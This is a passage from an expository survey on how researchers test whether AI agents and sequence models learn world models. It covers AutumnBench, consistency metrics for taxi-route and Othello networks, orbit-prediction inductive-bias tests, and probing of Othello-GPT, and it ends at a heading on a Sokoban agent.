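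Suppose we add a button to the key-and-door room that switches the frame between red and blue. One environment-level query is "Which keys can open the door when the frame is blue?" The possible answers are neither key, only the red key, only the blue key, or both. A recording of the blue key opening the door when the frame is blue isn't enough to answer this, because the red key might have worked too.

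The evaluator could ask the agent this in words, but that would exclude agents that can't use language. WorldTest instead turns the question into a *challenge environment*, a modified version of the original in which acting well amounts to answering correctly. Formally, the evaluator chooses a function

τ: (M, ξ) ↦ (M′, R, H)

where ξ contains the details of the question, M′ is the challenge environment, R is the scoring rule, and H is the number of steps allowed. For the question about blue frames, M′ could start with a blue frame and no button, and R could award a point if the door opens. The test then goes as follows:

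1. The evaluator tells the agent what type of challenge to expect, which actions and observations it will have, and the general form of the scoring. The details ξ stay secret.
2. The agent explores M without reward. It can reset the environment whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The evaluator draws ξ at random and uses τ to produce M′, R and H.
4. The agent forms a policy for M′ from what it has learned.
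5. The agent follows this policy in M′ for H steps.
6. The evaluator applies R to the resulting record of observations and actions.

Free resets make more actions worth trying. An agent that wants to win and has only one try at the door has to avoid the wrong key, but an agent that is free to explore can test that key, reset, and test the other one.

Because the agent knows the type of challenge in advance, it can still prepare to some extent. For instance, an agent that expects to be asked to spot a changed rule might concentrate on what normally happens. But it can't prepare a fixed sequence of moves, because it doesn't know which rule will change.

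### AutumnBench

Warrier and colleagues used WorldTest to build AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games or board games, while others simulate activities such as growing plants and building sandcastles. Seventeen involve chance. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, or wait. Each world has one problem of each of three types, for a total of 129.

| Type | What the agent does | Example with the key, door and button |
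|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watches a partly hidden recording and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options | Someone turns the frame blue and brings the red key. Is the hidden door open or shut? |
| Change detection | Plays a version in which one rule changes partway, and names the first frame that shows it | The button stops repainting the frame |
| Planning | Brings part of the grid to a target arrangement, with no resets | The door is open and the red key is still where it started |

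Agent C always takes the red key, so it would fail the planning example, where the player must repaint the frame and leave the red key alone to reach the target.

Masked-frame and planning problems score 1 or 0. In change detection, the correct frame t* is the first at which the observations would have been impossible under the original rules. This definition matters in worlds with chance, where an unusual event needn't mean that a rule has changed. An agent scores 1 for naming t* or the frame before it, and 0 for any earlier frame. If it names a later frame t, it gets partial credit:

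score = 1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

For example, an agent that names frame 40 when the correct answer is frame 20 scores 0.71. The score never drops below about 0.2, however late the answer is.

### How people and models scored

The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested five language models from 2025. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. These are the models' scores as percentages, with a random player for comparison where one is available:

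| Player | Masked frame | Change detection | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Random player | 16.7 | – | 39.9 | – |

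Warrier and colleagues based the human score of 90.2% on the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores on each problem, rather than the average. They chose the 80th percentile because online participants vary in effort, and they wanted to represent someone who was paying attention. On a problem scored 1 or 0, the human score is 1 if at least five of the 20 people succeed.

Each model, by contrast, had a single run at each problem. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of passing each pass-or-fail problem. It would score about 40% with one run at each, but about 95% if it had 20 attempts at each and we scored them the way the researchers scored people's. At the other extreme, a model that always passes the same 40% of the problems and always fails the rest would score 40% either way. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since every model failed all three tasks in 12 of the worlds. People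 may well have been much better than these models, but the gap between 39.9% and 90.2% doesn't measure how much better.

Some of the models' scores are also close to what luck can produce. Each Gemini model got 11 of the 43 masked-frame problems right. A player who guesses on all 43 gets about 7 right on average and has a 9% chance of getting at least 11. Opus 4.6 got 19 right, which guessing can't plausibly explain.

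In planning, the random player did better than all five of the 2025 models. This doesn't show that the models played worse than chance, because the random player had up to 1,000 steps to reach the target, while the models could quit when they were stuck. But the random player always reached the target in nine of the worlds, so success there is little evidence that a player knows the rules.

On the change-detection problems, any correct or late answer earns at least about 20%, so Claude 4 Sonnet's average of 9.5% means that it scored zero on more than half of them. It must often have reported a change too early or finished without finding one. Early reports would suggest that the model hadn't learned what was normal, since a player who knew the original rules would be less likely to mistake an ordinary event for a change.

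Opus 4.6's result shows that scores were rising, but the model is already old by the standards of late 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly that year, so people may no longer have a large lead on AutumnBench.

### What happened during exploration

People reset every world at least once. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, while the other 2025 models never reset in 3 to 8 of them. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets as experiments, returning to the start and repeating the same actions with one change to see its effect.

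To test this idea, they compared a window of actions just before each reset with one just after it. They found the longest sequence of actions that appears in both windows in the same order, then divided its length by the length of the window. If a player presses up, up, click before a reset and up, left, click after it, the shared sequence is up, click, and the ratio is 2/3. The ratio averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

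The interface probably accounts for some of this difference. For people, the game ran at three to eight frames a second and recorded a wait whenever they did nothing, while the models played without a clock and had to choose to wait. Waits counted as actions in the comparison, so a person who only watched the screen before and after a reset would have had a ratio close to 1. The researchers also acknowledge that they would need an experiment that manipulates resets to show that resets cause better learning.

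The share of rules that the models triggered suggests that their exploration was less of a problem than their resets imply. Each world's program contains rules of the form "when this happens, change that". People triggered an average of 92.5% of these rules while exploring, and the 2025 models triggered between 69.3% and 82.5%. Each model tended to score higher on worlds where it had triggered more rules, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. But a model that triggers four fifths of the rules and scores 26% has evidently failed to use much of what it saw.

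The researchers report that models often kept relying on the rules they had inferred, even after noticing that the test contradicted them. According to its notes on one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys while exploring, watched a blue cell move, and concluded that the keys controlled the cell in reverse. It also noted that clicking did nothing. In the test recording, the cell moved when nobody pressed anything, and more blue cells appeared after some clicks. The model wrote that this was different from what it had seen, then tried one new pattern after another. It never considered whether the cell had been moving by itself all along.

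This is a failure to revise a belief, but poor exploration came first. The notes record tests of every arrow key and several clicks, but no test of waiting. Waiting once or twice would probably have shown that the cell moved without the keys.

### Why a knowledgeable agent can still score badly

AutumnBench scores only what an agent does, so people, trained networks and language models can all take the same test. Nobody has to inspect an agent's internal activity or trust its account of what it learned. But a low score doesn't show where the agent went wrong. It may have explored too little, forgotten what it saw, drawn the wrong conclusion, or planned badly.

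Warrier and colleagues showed that an agent can have every rule of a world and still lack good ways to use them. Their agent had the actual program for each world and could simulate any action correctly, but it still did significantly worse than the human aggregate on all three types of problem. In planning, it searched through sequences of actions only up to a fixed limit, so it couldn't reach a target that took too many steps. In change detection, it compared simulations of the original and changed worlds, but simulations of a random world can differ by chance.

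Limited memory may also have hurt the language models' performance. They saw the full history of their moves and could keep notes, but the software, like the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, discarded their private reasoning after every turn. A model could therefore have lost any rule it had worked out but not written down.

The wording of the instructions also made some difference. On 24 of the problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 6% and 26% across four versions of the prompt, and no version was best for all three models tested. With one run per problem, luck could account for much of that range.

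Two further controls would help show why a model failed. The evaluator could give the model a record of a thorough person's exploration in place of its own. If the model's score rose sharply, it had been exploring badly. The evaluator could also state the rules just before the test, as with the rule cards in WITNESS, to see whether the model had failed to work them out or failed to use them.

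## Checking whether the agent's predictions fit one consistent world

AutumnBench compares an agent's answers with what its world does. An evaluator can also compare an agent's predictions with one another. Suppose a player in the key-and-door game picks up the red key and can reach the red-framed door by two routes. The route doesn't affect what can happen next, so an agent that knows the rules should predict the same possibilities after either one. If the player picks up the blue key instead, the agent should predict something different, because the door won't open.

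In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two measures, which they applied mainly to networks that learn to predict the next move in a sequence. Such a network receives only the moves so far, so it has to work out the current state from them.

### The continuations that separate two states

The measures apply to environments that behave like a *deterministic finite automaton*, a system with finitely many states and moves in which each move from each state leads to exactly one next state. An illegal move leads to a rejecting state with no way out. Board games and driving around a street map both fit this description.

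Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. So for any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one but not the other. That continuation may be very long, so testing only the next move can miss the difference.

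Let W(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and let M(s) be the set that the model accepts after history s. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, which Vafa and colleagues usually set at 1%. The *boundary* between two states, B_W(q₁, q₂), contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ only at their last move. The model's own boundary, B_M(s₁, s₂), is the same thing with "legal" replaced by "accepted". If history s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂, then

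boundary recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |B_M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M(s₁, s₂)|

where M(s₁) \ M(s₂) means everything in the first set that isn't in the second. Recall is the share of the real differences between the two states that the model recognises. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

*Distinction* is the average precision and recall over pairs of different states. *Compression* uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. Both histories allow the same continuations, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. Because nobody can check every continuation, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 that the model accepted after the first history and failed the pair if the model rejected any of them after the second.

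### A model that ignores the board

The older test of such a model measures how often its top prediction is a legal move. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that predicts exactly the legal next moves after every history has recovered the whole automaton. But a model can be right about the next move nearly always and still have recovered little of the automaton.

One example is a version of Connect-4 in which the players keep dropping disks into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if the column has room. A model could always give each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far.

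If each of the seven columns is 1,000 high, it can hold 0 to 1,000 disks, and it is full at only one of those 1,001 counts. No column is full in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states, and in those states any prediction the model makes is legal.

Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds three disks on one and five on the other. The shortest continuation that separates them is 996 consecutive disks in that column, since the second board has room for only 995. The model accepts this continuation after both histories, so it fails to distinguish the boards. It accepts every continuation after every history, so its boundary recall is zero for every pair of states.

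Its compression score, however, would be perfect, because a model that treats all histories alike also treats equivalent histories alike. An evaluator therefore needs both measures.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and took the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions. They generated the routes in three ways:

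- The shortest paths between the two ends of each ride, which gave 2.9 million sequences.
- Noisy shortest paths, which are the shortest after random changes to the street lengths that imitate traffic. This gave 31 million sequences.
- Random walks between random intersections, which gave 91 million sequences.

They trained a separate network on each set. All three networks usually produced valid routes between places that hadn't been paired in training, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

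| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks don't differ in the first column. The other columns show that the two networks trained on efficient routes often failed to tell different states apart and usually treated two routes to the same state as if they led to different states. The random-walk network told states apart almost perfectly but failed half of the compression tests.

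The random-walk network had the most data and was much larger than the shortest-path network. But the noisy-path network did no better than the shortest-path network, even though it had ten times as much data and was the same size as the random-walk network. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than size, since a taxi that always takes an efficient route shows very little of what happens elsewhere.

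To see what these errors look like on a map, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes with the random-walk network and tried to draw a street plan that would make them all possible. Their program used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal turn, it added a false street, choosing the one that made the longest stretch of the remaining directions work. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could only exist as flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The program drew a much more sensible map from these, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

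They then forced the taxis to take detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
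| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path sequences average about 40 items, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects only about a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that nearly every route with a detour failed. When the evaluators substituted the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, the random-walk network's score at a 75% chance of a detour fell further, to 0.51.

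### Losing one's place on a correct map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the random-walk network. They examined its internal activity and found an accurate representation of the intersections and the streets between them. They argue that the network sometimes represents the taxi's position on this map incorrectly and then outputs a turn that would be legal somewhere else.

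One of their experiments helps explain low compression scores. They took pairs of 12-move routes to the same intersection and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. In 419 of 420 cases across all the distances, the network's activity after both routes still indicated the correct intersection. So most pairs that failed did so because the network made errors in tracking its position later, during the continuation, and not because it represented the two routes as ending in different places.

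The longer continuations explain little of the drop in the score. Continuations to the farthest destinations were about five times as long, so if each move had remained equally likely to cause a failure, the score would have fallen only to about 0.983⁵, or 0.92. Illegal moves also rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

Forced detours put the network in a similar position. The least likely legal turn nearly always leads away from the destination, so the taxi is soon many moves into its ride and still far from where it needs to go. In the detour test, 32% of states were at least 40 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go, compared with only 0.4% in rides like those in training.

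Beckmann and colleagues' explanation is that the network loses track of its location. To test this, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of detour rides that reached the destination rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but even with this correction, 28% of detour rides still failed.

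Their defence applies only to the random-walk network. They could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections from its activity, but only 13% and 17% from the activity of the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths, respectively. Those two seem to lack much of the map. The compression and detour scores can't show whether a network lacks the map or has a good map but tracks its location poorly. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the taxi will arrive, but the two problems would need different repairs.

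Changes to the training method have so far helped only a little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest-path data to predict several turns ahead and to keep their internal states in line with the true route. Compression precision rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of routes that were valid with 1% detours rose from 0.692 to 0.733.

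In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next move. They prove that if a network predicted both its next state and the next move perfectly, its current state would contain everything from the history that matters for the future. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk networks of the same size, this method raised compression from 0.523 to 0.556 and detour success from 77.5% to 78.5%.

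### A model that passes

Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing networks that predict moves in Othello, a game in which players place disks on an 8 by 8 board and flip their opponent's. One had learned from championship games and the other from synthetic games. Both nearly always predicted legal moves.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
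|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The network trained on synthetic games scores nearly perfectly on every measure. A network can therefore pass these tests after learning only from sequences of moves, so the taxi networks' failures don't reflect a general limit of this kind of training.

Part of the championship network's poor result may not reflect a failure to learn the rules. Champions rarely make terrible moves, so a network that predicts champions well should give those moves a very low probability even if it has learned that they are legal. The distinction test counts this low probability as a rejection. The detour test avoids this ambiguity because the network only has to continue with legal moves of its own after an unexpected but legal move. It usually failed to do so.

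Vafa and colleagues also applied a version of the test to eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave each model two sets of clues about three people in three seats. The two sets were worded differently but allowed the same seating arrangements. For each set, the model judged whether five further clues could be true, and the pair failed if the verdicts differed on any of them. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score, the share of pairs that passed, was 0.21. If its verdicts were independent from one clue to the next, that score would mean its two verdicts on each clue matched about 73% of the time. That rate is still poor for such a small puzzle, but the all-or-nothing scoring makes the result look worse.

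### The probability threshold

The scores also depend on when a move counts as accepted. With a threshold of 1%, a turn that has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another is a contradiction, although the two predictions are almost the same. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds, using smaller samples. The random-walk network scored as follows:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
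|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the network accepts almost anything and starts to resemble the Connect-4 model that ignores the board. No threshold gives it a perfect score on all three measures, so we can be fairly confident that it falls short, but much less confident about how far. At 0.01% it looks like a rather good model with some flaws, while at 10% it fails most of the compression tests.

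In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. They call a model *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal history. One counterexample disproves soundness, so they search for one. In their chess tests, an opponent plays legal moves as White and tries to provoke an illegal reply.

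None of the 24 trained models was sound. One that had learned from 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when White played the moves the model rated most probable. The rate was 67% when White played at random, and 97% when White chose each move to maximise the probability of an illegal reply. Testing against only the first kind of opponent would have made the model look much better.

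Training on random games wasn't clearly better here, unlike in the taxi and Othello experiments. A model trained on 16 million games between people made an illegal move in only 11% of games against opponents that moved at random. It may have learned the rules better, or it may have won quickly and had fewer chances to make an illegal move.

### Planets, Kepler and Newton

A network may also predict well in one task but have learned nothing it can use in another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examining how it generalises. Any learner has to guess about cases it hasn't seen, and its tendency to favour some guesses over others is its *inductive bias*. If a network has learned the states of an environment, its guesses should depend on those states.

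In the simplest version, the evaluator assigns 0 or 1 at random to each state, trains the network on a few examples, and repeats this with many random assignments. Let φ(x) be the state that history x leads to, and let m(x) be the network's guess after this extra training. The two measures, before rescaling, are

respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

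They play the same roles as compression and distinction. A network that always guesses 1 would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

The best-known experiment in the paper uses a continuous version of this test. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newton's mechanics, the future of an orbit depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When the researchers trained the network on simple functions of these quantities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

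They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should follow Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law in all five samples when applied to a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. So the data and the search program were adequate, though that predictor didn't have to infer those values.

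The network may still have learned a world model. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits by describing them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with forces. A network that did the same would fail a test for Newton's law even if it had learned a good description of how planets move. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they can test only for a world model they specify in advance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for both kinds of model. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which would make distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

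When the network saw 100 past positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only two, it encoded the force better (0.999) than the dimensions of the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits better, so normal training does not favor Newton's account.

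This shows that the original failure depended on the network's design, but it is weaker evidence that the new network has learned Newton's law. Every sun in the new experiment has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position, and the network never has to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force inside the network, which doesn't establish that the network would use it to learn a new task.

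Vafa and colleagues applied the simpler version of their test to Othello. Networks tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is reasonable for a network that only has to predict moves, but it leaves out information that another task might need.

One comparison in the paper makes the Othello scores harder to interpret. Training a transformer, the type of network used in the taxi experiment, on Othello moves lowered its score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its score for respecting them unchanged. But when it was then trained to predict which player had more disks on the board, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network that hadn't been trained on moves. Training on moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the two scores didn't measure.

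### Using the test on an agent

All of these networks predict sequences rather than pursue a goal. An agent does pursue one, so it may give an action a low probability either because it treats the action as impossible or because it treats it as a bad choice. A key-and-door agent that has learned the matching rule would never carry the wrong key to the door, but it should be able to predict what would happen if it did. An evaluator should therefore compare the agent's predictions about the results of actions, not its probabilities of choosing them.

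To use the distinction measures, the evaluator also needs to know the environment's true rules, so they can work out which continuations are legal from each state. The compression test compares the agent's predictions only with one another, so the evaluator just needs to know when two histories have led to the same state. Any game program that can save and compare its states can provide this information, even if nobody has written out its rules.

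But an agent can pass the compression test too easily if it sees the whole state. When two routes end in identical screens, an agent that uses only the current screen will make identical predictions, whether or not it has learned the game's rules. The test is more informative when the agent has to remember something, such as which key it picked up several rooms ago.

An agent's predictions can also be consistent but wrong. Suppose an agent believes the red key opens every door. It will make the same predictions after any two histories that lead to the same state, so its compression score will be perfect. To catch the mistake, the evaluator has to compare a state where the agent holds the red key and the door has a red frame with one where it holds the same key and the door has a blue frame, and see that the agent expects the door to open in both.

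## Looking for the rules inside the network

A network can contain the right information and still make inconsistent predictions. The random-walk taxi network, for example, encoded the street map in its internal activity but often made navigation errors. Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can look for such information directly, usually with a *probe*, a small model trained to extract a chosen fact from that activity.

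### Building a probe

Suppose the key-and-door agent picks up a key several rooms before it reaches the door, and the screen doesn't show what it is carrying. To find out whether its network keeps track of the key, an evaluator can:

1. Run the agent on many levels and record its *activations*, the numbers that the network's units produce, at chosen moments.
2. Label each recording with the fact of interest, here whether the agent is carrying the red key or the blue one. The game program supplies the labels.
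3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers "red" if the total is high enough.
4. Test the classifier on levels it hasn't seen.

A probe's test cases have to be new to it. Successive moments in one run are nearly identical, so a probe trained on some of them can do well on the others from memory. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, where they probed an agent in a key-and-door grid, by putting each state of the game entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

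A *nonlinear probe* has its own layer of hidden units, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. It can find facts that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

### When the probe does the work

A probe's high accuracy shows that a fact can be computed from the network's activations, but not that the network has computed it. If the activations preserve everything on the screen, a powerful enough probe can learn any fact that follows from it.

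Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model. For their *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help to predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then calculated

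selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that the network itself had sorted words that way.

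Low selectivity can result from what the activations contain, rather than from a flaw in the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the activations contain nothing useful for the control task. They usually contain the identity of each word, and a method that is good at extracting information may use it to recover the random labels too.

A control task for an agent should preserve any shortcut the probe could use to predict the label. In the key-and-door game, agents carry a key more often late in a level, so a probe could predict whether the agent has one from the step number. An evaluator could check for this by shuffling the labels among moments with the same step number and training a second probe on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes of a language model's reasoning,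 where a state's position in the reasoning partly predicts the label. All 50 of its main probes did better than their shuffled controls.

Another control is to train the same probe on the agent's raw observations. If the probe does just as well on these, the network may only have copied its input. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) makes this comparison for language models that play simple strategic games.

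A network may represent a fact but never use it. To test whether it does, researchers *intervene* by changing the activations to represent a different fact, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. If the agent is at a red door with the red key and the evaluator edits "red key" to "blue key" in the activations, an agent that uses this information should go back for the red key. The evaluator should also try random edits of the same size, because any large disturbance might change what the agent does.

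### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both methods is on Othello-GPT, the pair of Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues later tested for consistency. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one on championship games and the other on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each network learned to predict the next move from only a list of earlier moves, such as "C5", with no description of the board.

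A legal move in Othello has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Knowing who owns each disc therefore helps to predict legal moves. The top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained another network on the rest. That network's error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%.

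They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer, as percentages:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Probes on an untrained network did better than that, so even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, but much better on the trained networks. This suggests that training produced a representation of the board, and that the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

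Li and colleagues intervened by choosing one square and adjusting the activations until the probe classified that square as a different colour. They had to do this in several successive layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the original colour from unaltered activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error.

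When judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's predictions therefore depend on its representation of the board, and it hasn't just memorised which moves follow which games.

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property of each disc. When they trained a linear probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, its best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

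"Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black has fixed weights, so it can't reverse its reading of "mine" every turn. A nonlinear probe can combine ownership with whose turn it is. A probe may therefore fail only because the network represents the environment in different terms from the evaluator's.

The simpler encoding also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found that the network represents which discs each move flips, which is closer to the transition rule because it describes how the board changes.

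But the network doesn't always compute the full board before predicting a move. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal, so the network can probably use simpler cues. Editing its internal board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it uses more than one method.

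### One rule or many local ones?

The probes and interventions don't show how the network works out the board. A program would replay the game, applying the flipping rule after each move. Othello-GPT can't replay a long game one move at a time, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

Later researchers argued that the network instead combines many *heuristics*, rough rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from this earlier work. One unit responds when the latest move was at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but the unit responds regardless of who owned the discs, so other units must correct the shift when it is wrong. The unit also doesn't cover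 similar lines elsewhere on the board.

To find out how common such units are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity with a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees at most four questions deep explained at least 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer.

They then switched off the units that a tree linked to one way of making a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. They compared positions where that diagonal made the move legal with positions where a different line did. For squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the diagonal cases and 0.76% of the others. So the units do roughly what their trees describe, but the network usually worked without them. Other researchers have found mechanisms in Othello-GPT that track ownership changes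 without following simple rules like these.

These findings don't contradict the earlier ones, because a network can piece together an accurate internal board from many heuristics. The successful edits on impossible boards don't settle whether the network has learned the rules. Each heuristic checks only a few squares, and a board that is impossible as a whole may still be made up of familiar local patterns.

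On a larger board, a general flipping rule would still work, but heuristics tied to particular squares would not cover the new ones. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) considers it reasonable to credit Othello-GPT with a systematic understanding of the game. That seems fair for tracking discs and legal moves on the usual board, where the network trained on random games passed nearly all of Vafa and colleagues' tests. But its training on lists of random moves did not require it to learn the goal rule, that the player with the most discs wins.

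### Plans in a Sokoban agent

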